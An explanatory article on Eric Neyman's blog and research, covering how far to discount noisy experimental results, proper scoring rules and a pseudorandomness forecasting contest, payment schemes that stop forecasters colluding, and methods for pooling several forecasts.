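# Unexpected Values: Eric Neyman's blog on forecasting, scoring and AI alignment

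## What is the blog about, and how much should you believe a noisy result?

Unexpected Values is the personal blog of Eric Neyman, a theoretical computer scientist who works on reasoning under uncertainty. Neyman's academic homepage lists its subjects as "math, philosophy, statistics, politics, and other things I find interesting". Neyman wrote some of the posts as a PhD student at Columbia University, where Tim Roughgarden supervised Neyman's thesis on the theory of forecasting. Neyman first interned at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2022 and became a researcher there after Columbia. ARC does theoretical work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, and several of Neyman's later posts are about alignment. Neyman copies many posts in full to LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, or to the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to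 do the most good with limited money and time. Readers argue with the posts in the comments there.

The blog also covers elections, puzzles and amateur sociology. In *Great minds might not think alike* (titled "Alike minds think great" on the blog), Neyman argues that people underrate those who think differently because they judge competence by the skills they value themselves, and that society therefore needs "translators" who can explain one side's reasons in the other side's terms. In *Social behavior curves, equilibria, and radicalism*, Neyman (2021) orders people by how many others must do something before they will do it too, and uses the resulting curve to work out the equilibrium where a society will settle. A little persuasion usually shifts that equilibrium slightly, but sometimes it eliminates the equilibrium and behaviour changes in a cascade. Neyman has also run a pseudorandomness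 contest and worked out how to choose fairly among 2,021 people by tossing a single biased coin 24,251 times.

The posts on forecasting use a few terms from probability. A *prior* is what someone believes about a quantity before seeing new evidence. *Bayes' rule* is the formula for revising that belief. The new odds between two hypotheses are the old odds multiplied by how many times likelier the evidence is under the first hypothesis than under the second. For example, if a doctor thinks a patient is four times as likely to be healthy as ill, and a test comes up positive eight times as often in ill people as in healthy ones, then after a positive test the odds are 2 to 1 that the patient is ill. *Calibration* is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, they happen about 70% of the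 time.

The post that drew the most attention, *How much do you believe your results?* (Neyman, 2023), is about how much weight to give a prior against a new experimental result. Neyman assumes the experiment is honest and competent but imprecise, and asks how far it should change a reader's beliefs. Neyman linked the post on LessWrong on 6 May 2023, and the site curated it. Ruby, who announced the curation, remarked that the post has no new data or concepts, only some simple equations that turn out to contain something worth learning. LessWrong also runs a delayed yearly review to find the posts that have lasted. Posts from 2023 became eligible at the end of 2024, and this one was included in the Best of LessWrong 2023. Its score was 512 at some point after that.

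### Why an unbiased trial deserves half belief

Neyman asks the reader to imagine running a government programme that tests two thousand health interventions in randomised controlled trials, which decide by chance who gets the treatment. Each intervention has a true *quality*, measured in, say, extra years of healthy life per ten thousand dollars. Quality follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Nobody sees an intervention's quality, only its *performance* in the trial, which equals quality plus a random error that is also normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The trials are unbiased, so if an intervention of quality 0.7 were tested a million times, its results would average 0.7.

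The intervention with the highest performance is the best bet, since a better result always means a higher best guess of quality. But if an intervention has performance 4, the director's best guess of its quality should be 2, not 4.

People find the second answer hard to accept, and Neyman approaches it through a picture. Plot quality along the bottom and performance up the side, and the two thousand points form a tilted elliptical cloud. Someone who knew an intervention's quality and wanted to guess its performance would use the line with slope 1, which has as many points above it as below it at every quality. But the director is guessing in the other direction, and needs the line with as many points to the left as to the right at every performance. That is a different line, on which quality rises by half a unit for each unit of performance. (The line that many people draw by eye, along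 the ellipse's long axis, is neither of these. It marks the direction in which the cloud is most spread out.)

The algebra is short. Write $Q$ for quality, $N$ for the error and $P = Q + N$ for performance, and suppose the best guess about quality is some fixed fraction $\beta$ of performance. Now work out the average of $Q \cdot P$ twice. Because the error averages zero and has nothing to do with quality,

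$$E[Q \cdot P] = E[Q^2] + E[Q \cdot N] = \mathrm{Var}(Q).$$

Since the best guess about $Q$ given $P$ is $\beta P$, it is also true that

$$E[Q \cdot P] = E[P \cdot \beta P] = \beta\,(\mathrm{Var}(Q) + \mathrm{Var}(N)).$$

Setting the two equal gives

$$E[Q \mid P] = P \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q) + \mathrm{Var}(N)}.$$

When both variances equal 1, the fraction is one half. In the comments, Thomas Sepulchre asked why the best guess should be a fixed fraction of performance at all. For normal distributions, the reason is that with this $\beta$, the leftover $Q - \beta P$ is uncorrelated with $P$. Jointly normal quantities that are uncorrelated are also independent, so the leftover averages zero whatever the value of $P$. For other distributions, the best guess can be a nonlinear function of performance, which matters a good deal later.

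A performance of 4 is the sum of quality and luck, which vary equally, so on average half of it is quality and half is luck. Neyman adds that the same correction applies to every trial in the programme, so it isn't a penalty for having picked out the winners. A result of 0.4 shrinks to 0.2, though the absolute correction is bigger for the highest results. A director who announced raw results would be miscalibrated in a predictable direction, since the interventions that scored 4 would deliver 2 on average.

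The LessWrong user transhumanist_atom_understander used Neyman's formula to correct *Why the Tails Come Apart*, an older and popular post on the site. That post says that if one variable accounts for half the variance of another, a score 4 standard deviations above average on the first predicts only 2 standard deviations on the second. The correct prediction is 2.83, because a score measured in standard deviations should be multiplied by the correlation (about 0.71), and the post multiplied by its square. Neyman's formula does halve a performance of 4 to predict a quality of 2, but those numbers are in raw units. Performance has variance 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41, and a performance of 4 is only 2.83 standard deviations above average. It predicts a quality 2 standard deviations above average, which is about 0.71 times 2.83.

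### What happens with noisier trials

The next round has a thousand trials as precise as before and a thousand much noisier ones, whose errors have a standard deviation of 3 because the interventions are more complicated and the samples smaller. For the noisier trials, the variance of the error is 9, so the fraction falls to 1/(1+9), or 10%. A performance of 10, which the whole programme would produce about once, now implies an expected quality of only 1. That is better than 84% of interventions, but far less exceptional than the result suggested.

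Suppose there is money to promote ten interventions. The ten highest raw results all come from the noisy trials, because larger errors produce more extreme results, but after the discount the top ten almost certainly includes none of them. The best guesses from the precise trials have a standard deviation of 0.71 (half of 1.41), and those from the noisy trials 0.32 (a tenth of 3.16). The tenth-highest best guess among the thousand precise trials will be around 1.65. A noisy trial's best guess would have to be more than five standard deviations above the mean to reach that, and the chance that any of the thousand noisy trials does so is roughly one in ten thousand. Neyman concludes that a director who had known about the limit of ten would not have bothered with the noisy trials, or would have worked very hard to make them less noisy.

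Neyman then makes the case harder by supposing that the interventions in the noisy trials are better on average, by a whole standard deviation. This isn't far-fetched, since researchers may already have picked over whatever is easy to test. The discount now pulls each result towards 1 instead of 0:

$$E[Q \mid P] = 1 + 0.1\,(P - 1).$$

The typical intervention from a noisy trial now looks much better than the typical one from a precise trial. The single best-looking intervention will still usually come from a precise trial, at about 2.3 compared with 2.0 for the best from a noisy trial. But the advice to skip the noisy trials no longer holds, because it requires the two groups to start out equally promising. By the same arithmetic, the top ten interventions would now be split about evenly between the two groups, so a director with money for ten would want both.

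### When nobody knows how noisy the trial was

So far the director has known how noisy each trial is, but a reader of published studies mostly doesn't know this. The sample size gives a hint, though Neyman thinks most of the noise comes from methodological choices and local circumstances that may not appear in the paper. The reader therefore has to use the result itself as evidence about both the noise and the quality.

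Say the reader knows only that half the trials had noise 1 and half had noise 3. Performances from the first kind have variance 2, and from the second kind variance 10. By Bayes' rule, the probability $r$ that a trial with result $P$ was a precise one is

$$r = \frac{\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,e^{-P^2/4}}{\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,e^{-P^2/4} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{10}}\,e^{-P^2/20}},$$

and the expected quality mixes the two discounts in that proportion, $r(0.5P) + (1-r)(0.1P)$. Putting numbers into these formulas gives the following.

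| Trial result | Chance that the trial was precise | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 0.36 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 2.5 | 39% | 0.64 |
| 3 | 27% | 0.62 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.53 |
| 5 | 1.5% | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.2% | 0.60 |
| 10 | close to 0 | 1.00 |

A result of 4 should impress the reader less than a result of 2. Between those two values, the chance that the trial was precise falls so sharply that the loss of trust outweighs the increase in the result. At higher results the reader's estimate rises again, because the reader is already sure that the trial was noisy, and a tenth of the result still grows as the result does. The estimate returns to its level at 2 only when the result reaches 6.

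A world with exactly two kinds of trial is artificial, so Neyman replaces it with a smoother guess, in which the logarithm of the noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.7. Most trials then have noise between 1 and 3, with a long tail of noisier ones. This log-normal distribution describes the reader's uncertainty about the typical size of the errors. Given that size, the errors themselves are still normally distributed. Under this model, expected quality peaks at 0.57, for a result of about 2.8, then falls and never rises again. Because the noise has no upper limit, a more extreme result always suggests a noisier trial, and the discount grows faster than the result because it depends on the square of the noise.

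An expected quality of 0.57 is about the 72nd percentile, so no result could persuade this reader that an intervention belongs in the top quarter. The best of four interventions picked at random would probably be better than the one with the most convincing trial in the programme. Neyman notes in a footnote that if readers were rational, experimenters would therefore hope for results that are fairly good but not very good.

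Neyman's practical advice is to ask how far each study should move you from your prior, where a "study" can be as informal as noticing that you felt better this month on the days you ate broccoli. Reducing noise matters more than Neyman would have guessed. A single estimate of an intervention's effect deserves little weight unless the work behind it is very well done.

### How much depends on the bell curves

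Neyman ended the post by asking whether these conclusions held under other assumptions, and several readers explored the question. Fabien Roger ran simulations with differently shaped distributions. The top results were worthless when the noise was larger than the true differences in quality or had a fatter tail (produced extreme values more often), and trustworthy in the opposite case. When noise and quality had the same distribution, the discount to one half seemed to apply whatever the shape.

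We can show that last finding without a simulation. If quality and error are drawn independently from the same distribution, they are interchangeable, so each accounts on average for half of their sum. The 50% figure therefore doesn't depend on the distribution being normal.

Roger's rule of thumb was to ignore any result that probably had more noise than signal and to take the rest at face value, including results where the noise is half the size of the signal. This is a bit too generous. If quality and noise are normally distributed and the noise has half the standard deviation of quality, each result should still be discounted to 80%, so taking it at face value overrates it by a quarter. That error may not matter much for deciding which studies to look at.

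In a later review, the user bhauth liked the post but objected that Neyman presents the normal and log-normal curves as though they were the natural choices. bhauth would have preferred two general distributions, overlaid to show that the conclusion depends on which has the fatter tail, and that either can. The objection is strongest against the log-normal model, whose conclusion is also the most startling. Jan Christian Refsgaard supplied data that point the other way. More than 20,000 effects from the Cochrane database of medical trials, each divided by its standard error, closely fit a Cauchy distribution, which has very fat tails. With that prior, a reader should shrink small effects heavily and very large ones hardly at all.

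Neyman's reader distrusts a spectacular result, while Refsgaard's accepts it almost at face value. Part of the difference comes from the prior. If Neyman's log-normal model had a Cauchy prior on quality, a large enough result would become believable again, because extreme quality would be more common than extreme error. The rest comes from whether one trusts the reported standard error. Refsgaard's calculation uses that figure as given, and an effect twenty standard errors from zero can't be sampling luck. Neyman's reader suspects that the figure leaves out most of what could have gone wrong. Refsgaard's approach looks like the better guide for a large, well-run drug trial, and Neyman's for a single small study of a messy social programme.

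### Noisy measurements and partial ones

In LessWrong's 2023 review, Neyman limited the post's claims to *noisy* measurements, which equal the true value plus a random error that averages zero. The claims don't cover *partial* measurements, which capture some of the effects exactly and leave the rest to the prior. Suppose an intervention's quality is the sum of a short-term effect, which a study measures perfectly, and a long-term effect, which is known only to average zero. If the study finds a short-term effect of 4, the best guess for the total is also 4, with no discount. That guess will almost surely be wrong, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

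Both kinds of measurement are unbiased in a sense. Noisy measurements of a given true quality average out to that quality, while the true qualities behind a given partial measurement average out to that measurement. Neyman shows, by comparing variances, that a measurement can be unbiased in both senses only if it is exactly right. Noisy measurements vary more than the true qualities because noise is added to the truth, whereas partial measurements vary less because they leave out some of what varies.

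Neyman thinks real measurements are both, but above all "mind-bogglingly partial". His example is a $5,000 donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which trials suggest will save one life, or around fifty years of healthy life. That figure omits the suffering of the factory-farmed animals the rescued child will grow up to eat. It also omits the child's one-in-eight-billion share in deciding humanity's long-run future, which Neyman thinks far outweighs the other two effects.

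The distinction bears on an old dispute among effective altruists over whether to fund well-tested things, such as malaria nets, or speculative ones that could do enormous good, such as a researcher's long-shot idea for aligning AI. Neyman grants that the post counts in favour of the nets, but still thinks the best-looking speculative projects are better, arguing that "speculative" mostly means partially measured, in that one can foresee the direct effects but not the indirect ones. Neyman admits to not having thought this through very much and expects there are good counter-arguments.

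Neyman's defence treats the direct effect as a known quantity, which is nearly true for malaria nets because people have tested them in trials. The direct effect of funding an alignment researcher is usually a product of several guessed probabilities. Errors in those guesses are ordinary noise, so the estimate needs the usual discount before anyone considers indirect effects. Jotto999 had made a similar complaint under the original post, arguing that some cause areas are extremely noisy and that, past some point, a higher claimed value should raise the suspicion of a mistake faster than it raises the estimate. This is what happens to the right of the peak in Neyman's log-normal model. Charlie Steiner suggested that if quality follows a bell curve, no calculation of a huge impact will be credible, so advocates of a speculative project need separate evidence that some interventions really are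 that powerful, for example because a very powerful technology is on the way. Such evidence changes the prior and makes a large estimate easier to believe.

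## How should a forecaster be scored?

Forecasts can be dishonest as well as noisy, because a badly designed reward can make misreporting profitable. Neyman's PhD thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), gives the example of a weather forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain. Suppose you pay the forecaster the probability they gave to the weather that occurs. An honest report then earns 0.54 on average (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²), while a report of 100% sun earns 0.70.

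A *proper scoring rule* scores forecasts so that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs. (Some writers, including Gneiting and Raftery in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2004), call such a rule "strictly proper" and also use "proper" for rules under which honesty only ties for best.) The two best-known are the *quadratic score*, which Brier proposed in 1950, and the *log score*, which Good proposed in 1952.

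For a yes-or-no question, the quadratic score can be written as 1 minus the squared error, where the error is the distance between the forecast and 1 if the event happens, or 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is $p$ and reports $x$ expects to score

$$1 - p(1-x)^2 - (1-p)x^2 = 1 - p(1-p) - (x-p)^2.$$

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when $x = p$. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% but reports 80% loses 0.01 on average compared with reporting 70%, and one who reports 100% loses 0.09.

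The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Its expected value is $p \ln x + (1-p)\ln(1-x)$, which is also highest at $x = p$. A proper rule stays proper if you add a constant to it or multiply it by a positive number, so the two rules can be rescaled to agree at 50% and 100%.

| Probability given to something that then happens | Quadratic score | Log score, rescaled |
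|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 1% | 0.02 | −0.66 |
| 0.1% | 0.002 | −1.49 |
| 0% | 0 | minus infinity |

When an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance does almost as badly under the quadratic score as one who gave it 0.1%. The log score falls by another 0.83 each time the forecast probability is divided by ten, without limit.

Infinitely many other rules are proper. Under any proper rule, the graph of an honest forecaster's expected score against their belief bends upwards. Leonard Savage showed that, conversely, any curve that bends upwards everywhere gives a proper rule. If someone believes $p$ but reports $x$, their expected score is the height at $p$ of the line tangent to the curve at $x$. That line lies below the curve everywhere except at $x$, and the gap at $p$ is the expected score they lose by misreporting.

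The choice between the quadratic and log scores depends on what the forecasts are for. Users may take precautions whenever the probability passes some threshold, which differs from user to user. Gneiting and Raftery explain that a proper scoring rule in effect weights those thresholds. The quadratic score weights them all equally, while the log score weights a threshold of 1% about 25 times as heavily as one of 50%.

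### The pseudorandomness contest

In December 2020 Neyman ran a contest that shows how people fare under the quadratic score. In the first round, people had ten minutes to write 150 random-looking zeros and ones, using only their brains and whatever they had memorised. Sixty-two people sent in a string. Neyman mixed these with 62 computer-generated strings, and in the second round people stated the probability that each of the 124 was truly random. There were 27 entries, one from a team of two. Entrants scored 1 − 4(error)² on each string, which is the quadratic score rescaled so that an answer of 50% earns 0. Complete confidence earned 1 if right and −3 if wrong.

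The human strings did differ detectably from random ones. A random string of that length has only a 0.5% chance of containing no run of five identical digits, but ten of the 62 human strings had none. When Neyman averaged the entrants' answers, giving more weight to the better scorers, most of the human strings came out as probably fake, but only five of the computer's did.

The median score was −1.4 and the mean was −5.5. Fourteen of the 27 entries scored below zero, so those entrants would have done better by answering 50% every time. Neyman had guessed beforehand that 15 would be a good score, and five entries scored higher.

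Overconfidence hurt the entrants' scores. Under a proper rule, the score an entrant expected can be calculated from their answers. Someone who says 70% expects to earn 0.64 with probability 70% and −0.96 with probability 30%, or 0.16 on average. Every entrant scored less than their answers implied, though three came close. Neyman also calculated how far each entrant should have moved their answers towards 50%, where moving halfway would turn 90% into 70%. The best amount ranged from 7% to 82% of the way, and averaged 47%.

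In Neyman's example, a contestant classifies 70% of the strings correctly, which is better than almost anyone managed, but is 90% confident each time. A correct answer scores 0.96 and a wrong one −2.24, so the contestant's total is 0, because 0.7 × 0.96 equals 0.3 × 2.24. Saying 70% instead would have scored 0.16 per string, or nearly 20 in all, enough for fourth place. More generally, anyone who claims twice their real edge over a coin toss scores 0 under this rule. The average squeeze was about half, which means that the typical entrant was claiming roughly twice their real edge.

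Some of the apparent overconfidence was bad luck. One of the computer's strings had only 56 zeros and another had only 53. A batch of 62 random strings would include one as lopsided as the one with 53 only 2% of the time. Most people gave both strings a probability near 0. Neyman thinks that without these two strings, the three best-calibrated entries would have been about right and the rest would still have been overconfident.

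One reader thought this was too lenient on the entrants. A computer produces a string as lopsided as the first about once in 400 tries, but people rarely produce one either, and none of the 62 had. If people do so between once in 50 and once in 200 tries, then by Bayes' rule the chance that the string was random is 11% to 33%.

### Calibration and classification

Good calibration wasn't enough to win. One entrant answered 50% for 114 strings, 10% for six and 0% for four. This entrant had the second-best calibration in the contest but finished tenth because they lacked *classification*, the ability to tell the two kinds of string apart.

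The top two entries had these skills in different proportions. Ben had the best calibration and scored 25.8. Scy and William, who entered as a team, had only the fourth-best calibration, but they scored 28.5 because they were the best at classification. For each string, they plotted the average run length against how much the run lengths varied, and they distrusted any string that fell outside the narrow cluster formed by truly random ones. They were nearly sure that 13 strings were fake when Ben was not, and they were right about 11.

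Scy and William had also given a probability of 0% to three strings that turned out to be random. They lost 3 points for each string under the quadratic score, but would have lost infinitely many under the log score. Even if Neyman had counted 0% as 1%, Ben would have narrowly won under the log score. Neyman had chosen the quadratic score partly so that a much more discerning entrant wouldn't lose over slightly worse calibration. That seems right for a game, but it would be a poor choice for hurricane warnings, where being certain and wrong three times could outweigh a great deal of skill on ordinary days.

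### Prizes for rank

As a prize, the highest scorers got to choose charities for Neyman's money. Several readers pointed out that this weakens the incentive to be honest. Someone who only cares about coming first should exaggerate, because that gives them a chance of a very high score and they don't mind a terrible one. One entrant had done this on purpose, preferring a 10% chance of first place and a 90% chance of a negative score to a guaranteed modest score.

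Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, note that proper rules encourage honesty when every forecaster is paid according to their score, and study what to do when forecasters compete for a single prize. Public forecasting sites also have incentive problems. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) includes a proof that the rule used by one of them, Good Judgment Open, isn't proper.

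Neyman replied that the top three finishers were among the four best calibrated, and that deliberate overconfidence is a bad strategy with this many strings, though it would make sense with ten or twenty. The arithmetic mostly supports this. An entrant who classifies 60% of the strings correctly, which was about average, has the best chance of reaching 28.5 by claiming about 74% confidence every time, but would still succeed less than once in a thousand attempts.

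But this shows only that gambling was unwise, and some people gambled anyway. Their answers look like those of people who overestimated what they knew, so the 47% squeeze probably overstates how much the entrants misjudged their own knowledge. Another entrant thought most of the overconfidence was unintentional, because people hadn't worked out how little they could learn from an apparent pattern.

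### Which rule rewards the most research?

A forecaster can be honest without having done any research. In *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (2020), Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg ask which proper scoring rule gives a forecaster the most reason to do that research first.

In the model, a coin has an unknown probability $p$ of landing heads, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Someone will flip it once tomorrow, and the forecaster must state the probability of heads. Today the forecaster can flip it as many times as they like, at a cost of $c$ per flip. If $k$ of $n$ flips land heads, their best estimate is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. The flips stand for any research that comes in pieces of equal cost. For example, weather forecasters run a simulation many times from slightly different starting conditions and count how often it rains.

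What matters is how sharply the rule's curve of expected scores bends. If $G''(p)$ is the curvature at $p$, one more flip after the first $n$ raises the expected score by about $p(1-p)G''(p)/2n^2$. The forecaster stops once this falls below the cost of a flip, after roughly

$$n \approx \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)\,G''(p)}{2c}}$$

flips. The typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it varies with the fourth root of the cost. To halve the error, flips would have to become sixteen times cheaper.

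Doubling all the payments would encourage more research under any rule, so Neyman and colleagues first scale the rules so that a forecaster who knows nothing expects 0 and one who knows the coin's bias exactly expects 1 on average. Suppose each flip costs 0.0001. Under the log score, the curvature is proportional to $1/(p(1-p))$, which cancels the $p(1-p)$ in the formula, so the forecaster makes about 160 flips whatever the coin's bias. Under the quadratic score, the curvature is constant, and the forecaster makes about 170 flips of a fair coin but only about 100 of a coin that lands heads one time in ten.

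The log score reaches about 99% of the optimum, meaning that the best possible rule would give a root-mean-square error 99% as large. The figure is 97% for the average absolute error and 99.8% for the fourth power of the error. The quadratic score reaches 94.6% for squared error and beats the log score only under measures dominated by large errors, such as the eighth power. Neyman reports a lesser-known rule that does better than either for squared error, reaching 99.7%. Its score is $-\sqrt{(1-x)/x}$, where $x$ is the probability given to what happened.

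These percentages are easier to judge as changes in payment. Because the error varies with the fourth root of the cost of a flip, switching from the quadratic score to the log score reduces the error as much as raising all payments by 20%. Switching from the log score to the best possible rule is equivalent to a raise of only about 4%, which seems too little to justify giving up a simple formula. The proofs apply in the limit where flips are very cheap, but simulations suggest that the ranking holds at more ordinary costs.

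### When forecasters collude

A further problem is that several forecasters can collude. Suppose three experts think an event has a 40%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and you pay each of them $100 times 1 minus their squared error. If the event happens, they earn $64, $75 and $99, a total of $238. If it doesn't, they earn $84, $75 and $19, a total of $178. But if they meet beforehand and agree to report their average, 60%, they earn a total of $252 if the event happens and $192 if it doesn't. They are $14 better off either way, and can share out the money so that each of them gains.

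The gain is the same in both cases because it depends only on how much the experts disagree. It equals $100 times the sum of their squared distances from the average (0.04 + 0.01 + 0.09). Chun and Shachter showed in 2011 that every proper rule allows this kind of sure gain, which they called *arbitrage*, whenever the experts disagree and each is paid separately.

A reader who had worked on geopolitical forecasting asked why this matters, since the payer would usually average the forecasts anyway. Neyman answered that the payer may want to know whether the experts disagree, to trust some more than others, or to keep track of who is accurate. The experts also needn't report the exact average. Any shared answer from 54.6% to 63.7% guarantees them a profit, so the payer can't work out from that answer what they believed. The reader said their project had paid people by percentile rank. Neyman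 replied that this would prevent arbitrage but probably wouldn't be proper, which is also the problem with prizes for rank.

Chun and Shachter asked whether any payment scheme could be both proper and free of arbitrage, and thought it "seems unlikely". Neyman and Roughgarden found one in *Strictly Proper Contract Functions Can Be Arbitrage-Free* (2021). Their scheme pays experts relative to one another. With two experts, you can pay each their own quadratic score minus the other's. Honesty is still best for each, since neither controls what is subtracted. The total is always zero, so they can't gain by colluding. With three experts, a zero total isn't enough, because two of them can still collude at the expense of the third.

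Neyman and Roughgarden's solution for $m$ experts is to subtract $(m-1)^2$ times the quadratic score of the *average* of the other experts' forecasts. To see why this works, let $e$ be an expert's own error and $E$ the sum of everyone's errors. The multiplier turns the average of the others' errors into their sum, so apart from a constant, the expert's payment is

$$(E-e)^2 - e^2 = E(E-2e).$$

Add this up over any group of colluders, and the total depends only on the sum of their errors. Moving their forecasts closer together without changing the average therefore gains them nothing. If they do change the average, they gain under one outcome but lose under the other. (The full scheme has one more term, which closes a loophole that can appear when some experts give an outcome a probability of exactly zero.)

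Here are the totals for the three experts, with a flat $300 added to each relative payment to avoid negative amounts.

| Payment scheme | Reports | Total if the event happens | Total if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate quadratic scores | 40%, 50%, 90% | $238 | $178 |
| Separate quadratic scores | 60% each | $252 | $192 |
| Relative payment | 40%, 50%, 90% | $144 | $324 |
| Relative payment | 60% each | $144 | $324 |

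The experts can no longer guarantee a gain by colluding, but they can still raise their expected earnings. Suppose all three believe the chance is 50%. If they say so, the relative scheme pays them $225 in total either way. If they all report 100% instead, they get nothing if the event happens and $900 if it doesn't, which is $450 on average. This isn't arbitrage, because they could end up with less than if they had reported honestly. But proper scoring rules are based on the assumption that forecasters maximise their expected earnings, and such forecasters would take the gamble. Under separate quadratic scores, three experts who agreed would have had no reason to collude.

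Neyman calls this *expected arbitrage*, and shows that if every colluder expects the group to gain, they can share the money so that each expects to gain personally. Each receives what their honest report would have earned, plus an equal share of the group's gain or minus an equal share of its loss. It is not known whether any proper payment scheme can prevent this. When a LessWrong reader asked, Neyman gave a 70% probability that none can.

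## How should several forecasts be combined into one?

Before the April 2024 solar eclipse, Neyman had to choose between watching it from Mazatlán, Mexico, and from Montreal. The American weather model gave a 70% chance of cloud over Mazatlán and the Canadian model gave 20%. At that time of year the city is cloudy about 25% of the time. Neyman could have applied Bayes' rule if he had known what data each model used and how their errors were related, but he had only these three numbers.

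Neyman coined the term *algorithmic Bayesian epistemology*, also the title of the thesis, for problems like this one, where someone reasons with probabilities but can't take in all the information. With the eclipse, the obstacle was missing information. Other obstacles can be too little time to compute or talk, or experts who have reasons to mislead. The thesis also includes the work on paying forecasters and a chapter on circuits that grew out of Neyman's alignment research. Most of the remaining chapters are about combining several people's forecasts.

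### Choosing an average to match the scoring rule

Averaging forecasts of 0.1% and 50% gives 25.05%, and the result would hardly change if the first forecast were 1% or 0.001%. Averaging treats those three forecasts as nearly the same, as the quadratic score does. But a forecaster paid by the log score has had good reason to get a number like 0.1% right. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) argue in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* that anyone who picks a scoring rule has already judged which differences between probabilities matter, and should apply the same judgement when combining forecasts.

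Their method is called *quasi-arithmetic pooling*. It starts from the scoring rule's curve of expected scores, $G(p)$, where $p$ is an honest forecaster's belief. The slope of this curve, $G'(p)$, equals the forecaster's score if the event happens minus their score if it doesn't. In other words, it measures how much they have riding on the event. To pool several forecasts, find the slope at each one, average the slopes, and then find the probability $p^*$ that has this average slope:

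$$G'(p^*) = \sum_i w_i\,G'(p_i).$$

The weights $w_i$ add up to 1, and are equal if you trust everyone equally.

For the quadratic score, the slope is

$$[1-(1-p)^2] - [1-p^2] = 2p - 1.$$

Averaging $2p-1$ amounts to averaging $p$, so the pool is the plain average. For the log score, the slope is

$$\ln p - \ln(1-p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is the log odds. A forecast of 50% has log odds of 0 and a forecast of 0.1% has log odds of −6.91. The average is −3.45, which converts back to about 3.1%. (With more than two possible outcomes, the slope becomes a gradient, with one component for each outcome.) The choice matters much less for moderate forecasts. For the eclipse, averaging log odds gives 43% instead of 45%.

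Statisticians had studied both of these averages for decades, but Neyman and Roughgarden believe they were the first to notice that each one matches a popular scoring rule. Suppose a client pays you for a forecast using a proper scoring rule. You hire some experts, pay each of them by the same rule multiplied by their weight, and keep the difference. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that if you report the quasi-arithmetic pool, you make the same profit whatever happens, and that any other report would earn you less under at least one outcome. Here are the profits when two equally weighted experts say 0.1% and 50%, using natural logarithms for the log score.

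| Scoring rule | Your forecast | Profit if the event happens | Profit if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 25.05% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Quadratic | 3.1% | −0.32 | 0.12 |
| Log | 25.05% | 2.42 | 0.06 |
| Log | 3.1% | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Neyman describes this as a mathematical version of the wisdom of crowds, because the pool is certain to outscore the average member of the crowd unless everyone agrees. This guarantee is fairly weak, though, because it doesn't mean that 3.1% is the best estimate of the probability given everything the experts know.

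### Learning whom to trust

If the same experts answer many questions, you can learn their weights from their track records. You start with equal weights, and after each question you shift them slightly in the direction that would have improved the pool's score. This works because the pool's score, as a function of the weights, has no false peaks where the process could get stuck. Neyman and Roughgarden prove this for pools that match the scoring rule, but it can fail for other combinations of pool and rule.

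Their guarantee compares you with someone who knew the best fixed weights from the start. If the scoring rule is bounded, meaning that there is a worst possible score, then after $T$ questions your total score falls short of that person's by at most a multiple of $\sqrt{T}$, however inaccurate the experts are. The limit on the shortfall per question therefore halves each time the number of questions quadruples.

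The log score isn't bounded, so the loss on a single question can exceed the total loss on all the others. If experts give a probability of 0.00000001% to things that happen a tenth of the time, no way of learning weights can be guaranteed to work. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), the paper behind the thesis's sixth chapter, therefore assumes that every expert is calibrated, so that an outcome they give a probability of $q$ happens only a fraction $q$ of the time. With $m$ experts and $n$ possible outcomes, the chance that any expert gave the actual outcome a probability of $q$ or less is then at most $mnq$. For ten experts, a yes-or-no question and a $q$ of 0.1%, that is 2%. The penalty grows only with the logarithm of $1/q$, so large losses are rare enough that the weights still do well on average.

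Neyman thinks the assumption is reasonable for machine-learning systems, whose predictions people often combine, but it is harder to accept for human forecasters. Even the winners of his pseudorandomness contest were certain and wrong three times.

### Average, then extremize

Two forecasters are estimating a coin's chance of landing heads, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Each sees a different flip, and both flips land heads, so each forecaster estimates the chance at 2/3. Any kind of average of their estimates is also 2/3, but the right estimate given both flips is 3/4.

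Each forecaster has moved away from the prior of 1/2 based on only part of the evidence, so the combined estimate should be further from the prior than their average is. This is called *extremizing*. Here the right answer is 1.5 times as far from the prior as the average is. The factor would be 2.5 if ten forecasters had each seen a separate flip, and 1 if they had all seen the same flip, in which case the plain average would be correct. The factor depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, which someone combining forecasts usually doesn't know.

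Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, look for the method of combining forecasts that does best in the worst case. You choose a method, and then an adversary chooses what the experts know. Without some restriction, the adversary can make the experts' forecasts useless. Suppose two experts each see a random bit, and the quantity to forecast is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Each expert says 1/2 whatever they see, so no formula can recover the answer from their forecasts.

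They add the restriction that information has diminishing value, so an extra expert's knowledge is worth less the more you already know. Their exact condition, *projective substitutes*, is about how well one group of experts can predict another group's belief. The average squared error of that prediction must not increase when any further expert reveals what they know to both groups. Requiring only that each additional expert reduces the error of the final estimate by less than the one before is too weak, because it still allows cases where no method is better than picking an expert at random.

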